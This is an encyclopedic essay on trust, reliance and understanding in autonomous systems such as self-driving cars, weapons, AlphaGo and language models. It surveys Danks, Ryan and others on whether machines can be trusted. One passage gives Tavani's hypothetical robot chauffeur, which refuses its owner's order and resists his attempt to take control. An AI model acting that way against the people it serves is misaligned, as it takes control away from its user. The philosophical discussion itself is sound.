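# Trust and Understanding in Autonomous Technologies

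## What trust, reliance and understanding mean

Philosophers, psychologists and engineers study trust in autonomous technologies. Their central question is when people have good reason to depend on machines that act without step-by-step instructions. Driverless cars are a familiar example, and AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks on a computer with little supervision, are a newer one. The question is hard because people want these machines to cope with situations nobody planned for, so nobody can list in advance everything the machines will do.

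A passenger is riding on a freeway in a car that is driving itself. She could take the steering wheel in front of her, but nothing has gone wrong for forty minutes and she has a report to finish. She has to decide whether to stop watching the road.

In many cars, rules determine when the driver must watch the road. The Society of Automotive Engineers sorts driving systems into six levels, from 0 to 5. *Τι σημαίνει Αυτόνομη Οδήγηση Επιπέδου 1,2,3*, by Αλεξόπουλος, explains that the levels differ more in who has to watch the road than in how much the car can do. At Level 2, the car may handle an entire trip, including traffic lights and lane changes, but the human is still the driver and must watch throughout. At Level 3, the driver may look away under certain conditions but must stay available to take over. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within its designated conditions, and nobody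 has to supervise. Perez's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* describes Level 4 as Mercedes's eventual aim. By 2028, General Motors plans to sell a car that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, according to the Associated Press's *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’*, and several rivals have the same date in mind.

An automation level only defines the passenger's job, though, and is poor evidence that the car will handle the road ahead. Nobody in Waymo's driverless vehicles had to watch the road, yet in November 2026 California's motor vehicle department barred them from every freeway in the state after some drove into an active construction closure, as Walford (2026) reports in *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*.

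### Automatic and autonomous machines

A machine can run without human control and still be automated rather than autonomous. *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Devitt, 2018) calls a system automated when it is largely deterministic and pursues goals its makers fixed beforehand. Devitt's example is the karakuri, a Japanese mechanical figure whose movements are complicated but predictable. Cruise control that holds a set speed is also automated. In Devitt's account, autonomous systems learn and adapt, so their behavior becomes less determinate over time.

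Learning is probably not essential to autonomy. In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, a set of slides on weapons that select their own targets, Roff and Danks instead look for machines that respond to changes in context and plan beyond a local goal. They distinguish autonomy in planning from autonomy in learning. Their test seems better for the passenger's car. Its software may not change between updates, in which case it learns nothing during the trip, but it can still surprise her with the route it chooses around a row of cones. An autonomous system, then, is a machine that makes substantive choices of its own and so can act in ways its users did not expect.

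This changes what reliability means. Devitt compares a sailor relying on a compass, which does one thing repeatedly, with someone buried in an avalanche relying on a rescue dog, which has to cope with conditions it may never have met. Devitt treats the dog's adaptability as a higher-order kind of reliability. The passenger needs both kinds, because the car has to keep its lane mile after mile and also drive sensibly at a road closure unlike any it has encountered.

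### Reliance and trust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adopts the philosopher Richard Holton's account of reliance, in which relying on something happening means planning on the supposition that it will happen. A passenger who opens her laptop is acting on the supposition that the car will stay in its lane, even if she has doubts.

Psychologists have a fairly settled definition of trust. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) gives the most common version as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". A longer version adds an expectation that the other party will perform a particular action. By this standard, a passenger trusts a self-driving car if she is willing to let her safety depend on its driving. The definition doesn't require the car to have motives or to know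 that she is there.

Philosophers usually describe trust as reliance "plus some extra factor". The phrase comes from Katherine Hawley, and Durán and Pozzi (2025) organise their survey *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* around it. The main reason to think there is an extra factor is how people react to failure. People are disappointed when an alarm clock breaks, but they feel betrayed when a friend gives away a secret, and can fairly demand an explanation or an apology. Philosophers still disagree about what the factor is, with goodwill and commitment among the candidates.

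Monitoring also separates trust from reliance. People can rely on something while checking it constantly, but the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry argues that, past a certain point, the more someone monitors and constrains another person, the less she trusts them. It adds that people generally trust others to do particular things. Both points apply to the passenger. While her hands are in her lap and her eyes are on the road, she depends on the car to steer but not to notice the cones. Once she looks down at the screen, she depends on the car to do both.

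When a passenger in a self-driving car opens a laptop, a psychologist may call it trust and a philosopher may call it reliance, even though they agree on what is happening in the car. In the least committal usage, "trust" means an attitude of accepting vulnerability to another, whether or not that attitude is always more than reliance.

### Trustworthiness, perceived trustworthiness, trust and behaviour

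Using the word "trust" for four different things causes a good deal of confusion. Everett and colleagues separate them. Actual trustworthiness is the set of features, such as safety and dependability, that would make a car deserve trust. Perceived trustworthiness is the passenger's judgement of whether the car has those features. Trust is an attitude, the passenger's willingness to depend on the car. Trusting behaviour is what the passenger does, such as looking away from the road. In the classic psychological model, each leads to the next. A safe car looks safe, so the passenger becomes willing to depend on it and then looks away from the road. Everett and colleagues say this is far from a rule, and it is easy to describe trips on which any one of the four occurs without the others.

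Trustworthiness, perceived trustworthiness, trust and reliance can each occur without the other three. If the car drives very well on this road, but the passenger has just read about a crash, thinks the car dangerous and never stops watching the lane, only trustworthiness is present. If the car cannot recognise a closed lane, but she judges it safe after forty smooth minutes and is still too anxious to depend on it, she only perceives it, mistakenly, as trustworthy. Trust alone is odder but possible. She may have no view of how well this poor car drives, yet feel loyal to the brand and be quite willing to depend on the car, while the law makes her keep watching. Psychologists call such emotional trust affective, and trust based on evidence of ability cognitive. Finally, she may correctly think the car is bad and not want to depend on it, but end up relying on it because she falls asleep from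 exhaustion.

In September 2026, a US congressman asked the federal road-safety agency whether Tesla's system for checking on drivers works, after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The films show how the drivers behaved, but they cannot show whether the drivers trusted their cars or were simply tired, and they provide very little evidence of whether the cars deserved trust. Devitt gives a milder example of this gap between behaviour and trust. People accept privacy policies they think unreasonable because they want the service, and so depend daily on companies they do not trust.

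The gap between trust and reliance also appears in research data. Everett and colleagues cite studies in which people reported trusting an AI system and then did not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural preprint in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much in response to either. Many questionnaires combine "do you trust it?" and "is it reliable?" in a single scale, which mixes the attitude of trust with the judgement behind it. A finding that some feature "increases trust" is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers measured. Even then, it does not show whether the system is trustworthy. Engineers can make a car safer, but passengers form their impressions of it from the cues they happen to notice.

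### What makes reliance warranted

This leaves open whether the passenger *should* look away. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes two senses in which trust can be warranted. Trust is justified when it is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when its target really is trustworthy. Trust can be justified without being well-grounded. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely thought she was a competent professional. Their trust may well have been justified, given what a patient can normally find out, but it was not well-grounded.

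For machines, the useful notion is close to the justified kind. Reliance is warranted when there are good grounds to expect the system to perform in the situation at hand. A passenger who sleeps through a construction zone and arrives unhurt has been lucky, and her safe arrival does not make her reliance warranted. The grounds must also apply to the particular situation. Forty quiet minutes on an open freeway are some evidence that the system can handle open freeways, but much weaker evidence that it can handle closures.

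Experimenters generally score whether a person was correct to follow or override a system, because this is easier to count than whether she had good grounds for doing so. Reliance is called appropriate if she follows the system when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is called overreliance. A person with good grounds for her decisions should score well over many trials, but may not on any single trial.

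### Opacity

The passenger cannot follow how the car gets from camera images to a turn of the wheel. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) gives the standard definition of this condition, developed for computer simulation in science. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether its result deserves belief. Opacity is therefore relative to a person. A car's brakes may be opaque to the passenger but clear to a mechanic, and the passenger could learn about them in an evening class. A process is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of these elements, however much she is taught.

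Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that this leaves it unclear which elements are relevant. If a computation is divided into a few large stages, a scientist can know something about each of them, so the opacity vanishes. But when the elements are single additions, it is doubtful that every one matters. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek offer a repair, on which a process is opaque to someone who cannot survey all the steps of the justification, but Beisbart finds this too narrow as well. He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans have difficulty knowing and understanding why its outcomes arise.

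A deep neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, is opaque in both senses. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little over a great many examples until the network produces the desired outputs. The network is opaque in the first place because its computation is too long for a person to survey. A network that uses a billion weights for one output performs a billion multiplications, and a person who checked one every second, day and night, would need more than thirty years.

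But a second computer could quickly check all the multiplications and still leave everyone puzzled about why the car took a row of cones for an open lane. The steps in a climate simulation at least solve equations that scientists wrote and can discuss. The arithmetic in a trained network follows no rule that anyone wrote for recognising cones, and a single weight usually means nothing on its own. Beisbart limits his argument to simulations, but his broader notion fits neural networks better than the idea of uncheckable steps does.

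Specialist knowledge doesn't remove opacity. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, writes that neither users nor engineers of large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can survey the steps to an output in real time. He doubts that they always could afterwards, though he does not rule out that better tools will change this. But a system's opacity does not settle whether anyone may rely on it. Schliesser finds the same kind of opacity in government bureaucracies, which people have depended on for centuries with the help of audits and courts. Humphreys mentions an old question about scientific instruments, whether the user has to know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate.

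### Knowing, explaining and understanding

Suppose the car brakes hard on what looks like an empty road. The passenger might learn only that the braking was right, perhaps because a reliable engineer tells her so. Much everyday trust in technology is like this. In *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, Danks (2016) observes that people often trust a thing because they know what it will do, even if they don't know why.

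An explanation is an answer to a why-question, for example that a car braked because its radar had detected a lorry standing just over the crest of a hill. Some explanations come from the process itself. A post hoc explanation is one that a separate method generates afterwards to account for an opaque model's output. It can be plausible but wrong, and its faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the output.

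Understanding also depends on the passenger herself. Strevens (2024) holds that to understand why something occurs, a person must grasp a correct explanation, not just possess one. A true but highly technical message on the dashboard could therefore leave her with an explanation and no understanding. The usual sign of grasping an explanation is being able to say what would happen if things were different. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), mechanics who understand engines can make sense of unfamiliar ones and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Likewise, a passenger who understands the braking can say whether the car would have braked for a lorry on the hard shoulder. To understand the *system*, and not just this one stop, she would need to answer such questions across many situations. This matters for her decision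 about the laptop because that decision concerns future situations. Psychologists call the working picture she would use to answer these questions a mental model, and it may be badly wrong.

She may also feel that she understands the car when she doesn't. The same entry reports, from the work of the psychologist Frank Keil, that people often think they know how pedaling moves a bicycle but are quite wrong. An explanation can satisfy her without making her any better at predicting what the car will do.

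### Where the views part

People who accept all these definitions can still disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine. If the extra factor is something only people can supply, the passenger can rely on her car, but any trust she has must be in the people who built and licensed it.

They also disagree about whether a good record is enough. Durán and Pozzi set out the two main positions on what makes an AI system's outputs reliable. One is transparency, which means revealing the algorithm's inner workings. The other is computational reliabilism, the view that indicators of a system's reliability can justify belief in its output without insight into its workings. Those who do want an explanation disagree about whether it should faithfully report what produced an output, enable the passenger to predict the next one, or give her reasons she can assess for herself.

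Experiments are needed to show whether people can use an explanation. Everett and colleagues describe the evidence on whether interpretability raises trust as mixed. Even if interpretability clearly raised trust, the passenger might be no better at telling when to look up.

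## Trust from knowing what a machine will do or why it does it

In an essay that appeared on December 30, 2016, the philosopher and cognitive scientist David Danks argued that self-driving cars are hard to trust because of the very thing that makes them useful, their ability to decide for themselves what to do. He wrote it for a general audience, but it contains a careful argument with four premises:

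1. People can trust a thing because they know what it will do, or because they know why it acts as it does.
2. Autonomous systems are valuable partly because they do justifiable things that nobody expected, so people often cannot know what such a system will do.
3. People work out why others act by assuming that others think roughly as they do.
4. Autonomous systems do not think as people do, so this method gives wrong answers about them.

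If all four are true, the passenger could watch her car drive for a month without learning what it will do at the next unfamiliar junction, or why. Danks concludes only that people cannot come to trust a car as they trust each other "simply by watching it drive". This leaves open the possibility that they could develop that trust in some other way.

### Knowing what and knowing why

Predictability-based trust comes from knowing what a system will do. Danks trusts his computer this way because he knows how it will function, "including when it will break down". If it crashes every time he opens a certain file, it is a poor computer, but he can plan around the crashes. He stops trusting it when it starts to surprise him. Understanding-based trust comes from knowing why something acts as it does. Danks's wife sometimes surprises him, but he still trusts her because he knows her beliefs, values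 and personality.

Knowing why a machine behaves as it does can help people predict what it will do in new situations. LaRosa and Danks (2018), in *Impacts on Trust of Healthcare AI*, give the example of someone who trusts her car to start because it always has. That experience doesn't help her predict what the car will do in truly new conditions. If she also knew that cold weakens an old battery, she could expect trouble on the first night of hard frost. According to LaRosa and Danks, people can trust an artefact because they know why it behaves as it does, but they trust other people this way far more often. Knowing why doesn't always allow precise predictions, since a patient may know what her surgeon is trying to achieve without knowing where the next cut will go.

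The first premise is doubtful as a description of how people come to trust, because people trust many things they know almost nothing about. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats trust as an attempt to anticipate a system under risk, and adds that a user's success or failure in anticipating it does not show whether she trusts it. The premise is more plausible as a claim about good grounds for trust, but it still seems to leave out a very common one, which is a person's job. For example, a patient trusts a doctor she has just met because he is a doctor.

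LaRosa and Danks reply that people can learn what someone will do, or why, from that person's role. Everyone knows what a rubbish collector will do on Wednesday morning. A patient knows roughly why a doctor will act, even without having watched her work, because a medical licence certifies certain skills and a commitment to do no harm. A passenger might learn about her car in the same way if somebody competent had inspected and licensed it.

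### AlphaGo's move

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played a series against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo won the second game partly through a move that, according to Danks, no human player would ever make.

A spectator whose trust in AlphaGo depended on predicting its moves would have had reason to trust it as long as it played like a strong human. The strange move would have looked to her like a fault. By the standard that Danks applies to his computer, she should have stopped trusting the program just as it found a move no person would have found. DeepMind could have prevented this by restricting AlphaGo to moves that experts expected, but then the program would not have made the move that helped it win. It would also have been difficult for her to know why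 AlphaGo made the move. Andras, Esterle and colleagues write in *Trusting Intelligent Machines* that even a human expert can hardly retrace the moves of AlphaGo Zero, a later version.

The Conversation's *How to make robots that we can trust* gives the hypothetical example of software that assigns tasks to rescuers after a disaster. An order may seem odd to a rescuer who sees only her own street, but still be right for the whole operation. The software would be of little use if it only gave orders that rescuers would have chosen themselves.

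Intelligent behaviour can be predictable, since good drivers are intelligent and stop at red lights every time. Dr Cappuccio, a researcher quoted in UNSW Canberra's *Autonomous vehicles*, therefore overstates the case in saying that complex, intelligent behaviour is unpredictable "by definition". Danks needs only the weaker claim that an autonomous system will sometimes depart from what people expect, and that they can't tell beforehand when. He accordingly says that strong trust based solely on predictability is "arguably" possible only for automated systems.

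### The ball in the road

People are good at working out each other's reasons, and Danks thinks this is because they all reason in roughly the same way, though from different beliefs, desires and experiences. His wife doesn't know exactly how he will drive, but she knows the kinds of reasoning he uses when he drives. She doesn't have to study him to learn this, because people make such inferences continually and without noticing.

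The method depends on the other party being similar to us, and machine learning has made much of its progress by building systems that don't have to be. In Danks's example, a ball rolls into the road, and most human drivers slow down because a child may be running after it. A passenger in a self-driving car expects the car to slow down too. But the car may register the ball only as an obstacle and swerve around it without slowing, which alarms the passenger and may endanger a child.

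The example becomes more worrying if the passenger has experience with the car. Suppose she has seen it slow down for a ball three times and concluded that it is careful about children, but each time it slowed because traffic in the next lane left no room to go around. Both explanations fit what she has seen, and they lead to different predictions only when the next lane is empty. Until then, seeing the car slow down again will make her more confident in the wrong explanation.

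Danks's ball example is hypothetical, and he reports no test of a real car. An engineer could also train a car to slow down for balls, but the passenger still wouldn't know which other signs of danger the car doesn't respond to.

People also misread each other. LaRosa and Danks note that people tend to project their own values onto others, and that patients may assume their doctors share theirs. A patient taking lithium for bipolar disorder may hate the weekly blood tests he needs, and may decide that his doctor has the wrong values when she insists on them. Unlike the passenger in the car, however, he can ask for an explanation, and hers will draw on concerns he recognises, such as avoiding lithium poisoning.

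One solution would be to build cars that think like people. Danks says this would take new algorithms and a "massive change" in how engineers develop such cars. If machines have improved by solving problems in ways that people don't, requiring them to solve problems in human ways might also undo some of that improvement.

### Soldiers and autonomous weapons

Machines are harder to predict in war than on the road because the enemy changes the situation on purpose. In *Trust but Verify* (2018), Heather Roff, who studies ethics and military technology, and Danks argue that a truly autonomous weapon will not be predictable enough in war for soldiers to trust it by knowing what it will do. Soldiers would instead need to understand its values, beliefs and dispositions. Current military practices for buying weapons, training and deployment rule this out, so Roff and Danks conclude that soldiers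 currently have no way to trust such a weapon.

In their slides, Roff and Danks contrast how soldiers trust equipment with how they trust each other. A vehicle only has to be predictable and reliable, and its behavior has a purely mechanical explanation. Soldiers also need to understand their comrades' reasons, because training cannot cover every situation they will face together. Neither kind of trust fits an autonomous weapon, which can do something new even in a familiar setting and has no human reasons for soldiers to understand. Paradoxically, more autonomy therefore means less trust, at least for weapons of the near future.

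Roff and Danks suggest three remedies. An army could give each weapon a specialist handler, as it does with animals. It could have the whole unit train with the weapon, at boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Or it could change how it develops and acquires weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses. Roff and Danks think armies may need all three.

A handler might come to understand the weapon well, but the rest of the unit would then be trusting the handler. Joint training can't cover everything, as Roff and Danks point out, so it helps only if soldiers learn what the weapon prioritises as well as what it did on the last exercise. Changing development seems to go furthest, because engineers could then design the weapon with the soldiers' understanding in mind. British policy has moved some way in this direction. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*,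 a training card made with the defence laboratory Dstl, connects Roff and Danks's concerns to Ministry of Defence rules of November 2024, which require qualified staff, designs that operators can understand, and assessment throughout a system's life.

Soldiers' attitudes and behaviour towards autonomous weapons are mixed. Galliott and Wyatt (2020) surveyed officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy. According to iHLS's *Enhancing Trust in Manned-Unmanned Teams*, a significant majority of the 800 respondents would be unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous lethal weapons. But Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots* describes how the crew of an almost entirely automated missile battery deferred to its analysis, which led to deaths from friendly fire, including an American pilot's. CSET's *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teams* likewise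 says that people already tend to trust highly complex systems too much.

"No route to trust" is more plausible as a claim that soldiers' reliance on such weapons isn't warranted than as a claim that they won't rely on them, which is probably false. The battery's crew relied on the machine and apparently had no good way to tell that it was wrong this time.

Some military writers doubt that soldiers need anything like interpersonal trust. RUSI's *Trust in AI* holds that people can trust an AI system based on how they expect it to behave, without supposing that it has intentions or morals. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that American service members base their trust in AI partners on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight, none of which concerns the machine's character. But "values" here can mean something fairly modest that doesn't require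 a mind. In an interview, Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks says that in a novel situation people need to know what a system prioritises and what actions are available to it. RUSI also wants changes to military organisation and culture, so the two views are not far apart in practice.

### Trust and the trustor's values

Knowing what a machine prioritizes is not much use without knowing what one wants from it. Danks's later work puts more emphasis on what the person wants. In a talk described in AIES's *Invited talks* (2019), he argued that there are several kinds of trustworthiness, and that the relevant one depends on a person's goals and how they interact with the system. In *Trust, AI, and (Societal) Values* (2021), he gives the trustor's own values a critical role. In Personal AI's *The Future of Responsible AI* (2024), he defines responsible AI as AI that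 he has good reason to think will do "what I would have done" with its time, energy and knowledge.

Two doctors might be considering the same diagnostic system, which finds more tumours than they do but also raises more false alarms. The first doctor most fears missing a tumour, while the second has seen patients harmed by needless operations. Even if they agree about the test results, the first could have a good reason to rely on the system that the second lacks.

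Danks's formula is hard to apply in some of the cases that matter most. The doctor consults the system because she lacks its knowledge, so she often can't say what she would have done with that knowledge. The end of AlphaGo's game helped to show whether its strange move had been a good one, but it may never become clear which of two cancer treatments was the better choice.

Danks extends the account by asking what a medical community, rather than a single doctor, would need to trust a diagnostic AI. The community needs some way to agree on the values by which it will judge the system, so counting the doctors who trust it would not be enough. The two doctors above, for example, might work in the same hospital, which has to choose one setting for how readily the system raises an alarm.

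Licensing is one existing way to support trust. LaRosa and Danks say that whoever grants licences must publish standards that the wider community can review and criticise. For medical AI, they propose that an independent body oversee doctors' training with the system, that patients give consent after a real conversation about it, and that doctors offer a human alternative until the AI becomes the standard of care.

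A profession's values can also change. LaRosa and Danks describe how, until the late 1980s, Western patients largely left decisions to doctors, who treated health as the highest value. Patients have since become partners in their care, and their trust depends on the doctor finding out what they value. A machine that pursued only health would have suited the older arrangement better. Armed forces face a similar problem. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) lists defence personnel, the public and allied countries among those whose trust military AI requires, and these groups may want different things from it.

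### Predicting the result without the moves

AlphaGo also provides a good objection to the second premise. Spectators could not predict its moves, but anyone who plays a program of that strength today can predict that they will lose. Both are true because the program evaluates positions better than its opponent does. Similarly, the passenger needs to know that she will arrive unhurt, not which lane her car takes around the cones. A car could be very predictable in that respect even if it surprised her at every junction.

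Danks can accept much of this. In the Increment interview he says the predictability that matters is with regard to what the user intended. He imagines ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. He would not know how it would move through the room, and perhaps he wouldn't need to. But he also would not know whom it would consider hostile, and he would certainly need to know that.

His best reply is that Go is unusually well suited to this sort of prediction, because its rules define winning exactly and no move hurts anyone. Around civilians or cyclists, a machine's individual actions can hurt people, so they are part of the result. There may also be no agreed result to predict. In UC San Diego's *How Trustworthy is AI?* (2025), Danks says that AI systems will continue to struggle where it isn't clear what success means.

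The Go board is also the same every time. Danks tells Increment that researchers are good at making systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but not necessarily at making systems that notice when the context has changed. The passenger's closed freeway lane is one such change.

The objection is partly right. When success is easy to define, conditions are familiar and the intermediate steps are harmless, people can predict the result well enough to rely on a machine whose steps surprise them. LaRosa and Danks come close to saying this about medicine. They would have regulators apply ordinary performance standards to a machine that stitches the incision in front of its camera, with a doctor judging whether the situation suits the machine. They think nobody can write clear standards in advance for a system that must find the treatment that best balances a patient's interests, and they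 recommend regulating it more like a new drug. On an open freeway, the passenger's car resembles the stitching machine, but much less so at the closure.

### Machines that learn from human writing

The fourth premise is more dated than the others. Danks was writing about systems like AlphaGo, which solved one narrow problem in a very unhuman way. Large language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people often give reasons for what they do. If a user asks one what a ball rolling into the street might mean, it will probably mention a child. An AI agent built on such a model may therefore be much easier to understand than AlphaGo. Its user can consider what a person with the same instructions would want and believe, and may often guess correctly what the agent will do next.

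Danks could best reply that these systems may only seem easy to read. If a human driver mentions the child, that is good evidence that she will slow down, because her words and her driving depend on the same beliefs. A language model can produce the same sentence because balls and children occur together in its training text, even if whatever controls its actions gives no weight to children. People therefore have less reason to predict the system's actions from its words than with a human driver, though researchers can test how often the two don't match.

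Many people will take them as a guide anyway. *Humble Machines* (2022) reports that technical people, as well as the public, have a strong tendency to treat AI as human-like. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that users tend to trust AI systems' competence more when the systems behave in more socially oriented ways. AlphaGo's move at least looked strange, but a fluent agent may give its user no such warning before it does something she would never have expected of a person.

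The fourth premise has a further problem, which applies to cars as much as to language models. Danks concludes too quickly that inferences about a car's beliefs and desires will almost surely be wrong in important ways "precisely because" it has no human-like beliefs or desires. A chess player who says that her computer wants to trade queens may predict its next move well, whether or not a computer can want anything. The passenger's mistake in the ball example was to attribute the wrong aim to the car. If she had thought of it as wanting only to avoid obstacles, she would have expected the swerve.

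The premise is safer if it claims only that people's first guesses about a machine's aims are often wrong. How often will vary by machine, and experiments on how people attribute minds to machines can help measure it. The passenger would have struggled to correct her guess by watching three more balls. An engineer who knew the car's priorities could have corrected it in a sentence, although if the car uses a trained network, the engineer may have to run tests to learn what those priorities are.

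## The view that only people can be trusted

Suppose an engineer tests the passenger's car and tells her exactly what it prioritizes. By Danks's standard, she now has much of what she needs to trust it. Many philosophers would say she only has better reason to rely on it. In their view, trust is appropriate only between people, however much someone knows about a machine.

People who hold this view accept that machines can be dependable, and they use lifts and bridges like everyone else. Their view doesn't imply that she should keep her eyes on the road. They disagree with Danks about what is missing from her relationship with the car and who is responsible if it fails.

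### The betrayal test

In her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by whether its failure warrants a sense of betrayal or only disappointment. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. They relied on him without trusting him to be on time, which shows that people can merely rely on a person, too.

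Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applies the test to a dog that tears up a couch as well as to broken machines. Ryan thinks even the dog's owner has no grounds for feeling betrayed. The philosopher Herman Tavani offers a harder case. He imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. His wife urgently needs to get to hospital, so he tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, and it resists when he tries to take control. Tavani says he would feel let down, but he admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no alternative.

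People sometimes feel betrayed by their cars. This is no objection to the test, which concerns only warranted feelings. But this restriction makes the test less independent than it looks, because deciding whether Tavani may resent Johnny-Bot already requires some idea of what kinds of thing can wrong a person. The test shows where most people draw the line, but explaining why the line is there requires a theory of the extra factor.

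### Goodwill, the participant stance and commitment

Baier's own explanation is that people who trust someone depend on her goodwill, meaning that she cares about them at least a little. Karen Jones adds that they expect her to be "directly and favourably moved" by the thought that they are counting on her. A friend who keeps a secret only because telling it would get him into trouble doesn't meet this standard.

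A car could imitate part of this by using a cabin camera to leave larger gaps in traffic whenever the passenger looks down at her laptop. It would be responding to her dependence on it, but it would do the same for a mannequin with a bowed head, and it would not care whether she got home. Only the engineers who added the camera could have been moved by the thought of such a passenger.

Richard Holton objects that relying on goodwill isn't enough for trust. A con artist relies on his victim's kindness but doesn't trust her. Holton's alternative is the participant stance, an idea he takes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. It is the attitude people take when they deal with someone as a person rather than as a problem to manage. People who trust someone from this stance are ready to feel betrayed if she lets them down and grateful if she doesn't.

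The passenger might slip into this stance with her car and thank it for a smooth trip, but the car can't take the same stance toward her. It can't recognise her complaint as a complaint, or accept that it owes her better. A chatbot can produce an apology, which makes this inability less obvious. But a person's apology matters because it commits her to behaving differently, while a chatbot's commits no one unless the company behind it changes the system.

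Katherine Hawley thinks the extra factor is commitment. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet it. Goodwill isn't necessary, so a customer can trust a bank clerk who dislikes him. The account also explains why trust and distrust are sometimes both out of place. In an example from Durán and Pozzi, a patient neither trusts nor distrusts his physician to repair his car, because that isn't part of her job. On Hawley's account, trust and distrust would always be out of place toward a machine, because it has no commitments. If a car displays a promise to reach the airport by noon, only the company could have made that promise.

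Baier's and Jones's accounts would require a future machine to care about people before it could be trusted. Hawley's might require only that it could take on obligations and answer for them, which is still far more than a car does. None of these accounts shows that a machine could never qualify.

### Ryan's argument

Ryan turns these ideas into an argument against trusting AI. When one person trusts another to do something, he says, she is confident that the other will do it, believes him competent, makes herself vulnerable to him and may feel betrayed if he fails. What she has to assume about his motives depends on the account of trust:

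- On the *rational* account, his motives don't matter. Trust is a prediction, based on such things as his past behaviour.
- On the *affective* account, she expects him to act out of goodwill towards her.
- On the *normative* account, she expects him to do what he ought to do, given his commitment to her.

A passenger can be confident in a self-driving car, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it. Ryan thinks the public's low confidence in AI and AI's present lack of skill at some tasks are practical problems that may well go away, as they did with trains and telephones. The car fails the affective account because it feels nothing, so its decisions don't matter to it even if programmers give it states that work like motives.

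It also fails the normative account, which requires a trusted person to understand what someone is entrusting to them and to be "an appropriate subject of blame" if they fail. They must also be free to break the trust for a good reason. In Ryan's example, a man asks his friend to keep secret that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement. The friend would be right to break that trust by going to the police.

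Joshua Hatherley, a philosopher who has written on medical AI, makes a similar point by distinguishing between predicting that someone will do something and judging that she ought to. For example, a patient may predict that his surgeon will be late and also judge that she ought to check his allergies. She doesn't wrong him if she proves his prediction false by arriving on time, but she fails him if she forgets the allergies, even if everyone who knows her expected her to. Hatherley thinks that people can rely on a medical AI system because they can predict what it will do, but that it can't owe them anything. When people say that a smoke alarm ought to go off when there is smoke, they mean that someone built it to do that. If it stays silent, they blame whoever made it or let the battery run down.

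The car does satisfy the rational account, so Ryan has to show that this account doesn't describe trust. He uses Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour, so on the rational account they could trust him, which Ryan thinks is clearly wrong. He also cites Onora O'Neill's observation that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but needn't agree about whether to trust that person. For example, former enemies can trust each other enough to sign a peace treaty even though each has broken its word before.

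Ryan's employer is a good example of how people ordinarily use the word "trust". It is a weak objection to psychologists who define trust as willingness to be vulnerable, because they can accept everything Ryan says about the employer and keep their definition for their own purposes. Their findings about "trust in AI" would then be findings about willingness to rely on it. O'Neill's observation is also awkward for anyone who wants people to trust more. If trust can properly go beyond the evidence, it is a poor basis for deciding whether to look away from a freeway. The passenger needs the kind of judgement that informed people would agree on.

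Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and many current AI systems are much broader. But his reasons have little to do with breadth. Being able to discuss both law and biology doesn't make a language model care about its user, and no one can sensibly blame the model.

### Is trusting AI a mistake or a harm?

A category mistake treats something as a kind of thing it isn't, as when someone asks how much a promise weighs. If trusting a machine is a category mistake, it may still be harmless, just as calling an old van trusty misleads nobody. And someone who thinks machines can be trusted may still worry that companies benefit when people talk about trusting machines. The claim that trust in AI does harm therefore needs its own argument.

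In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which apply the idea to the technology, the organisations behind it and the wider system around it. Ryan objects only to including the technology. He argues that if people are expected to trust the machine, a company can blame the machine when something goes wrong. He prefers the term "reliable AI", which leaves responsibility with the people who develop, sell and use it.

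The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers of learning machines have too little control over them to be fairly held responsible. Ryan replies that companies are responsible for what they put on the market, even when it surprises them. If a highly automated car crashed because of a fault in its decision-making, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to defend itself by saying the car was autonomous. He accepts that this responsibility may make companies more cautious, and thinks it should.

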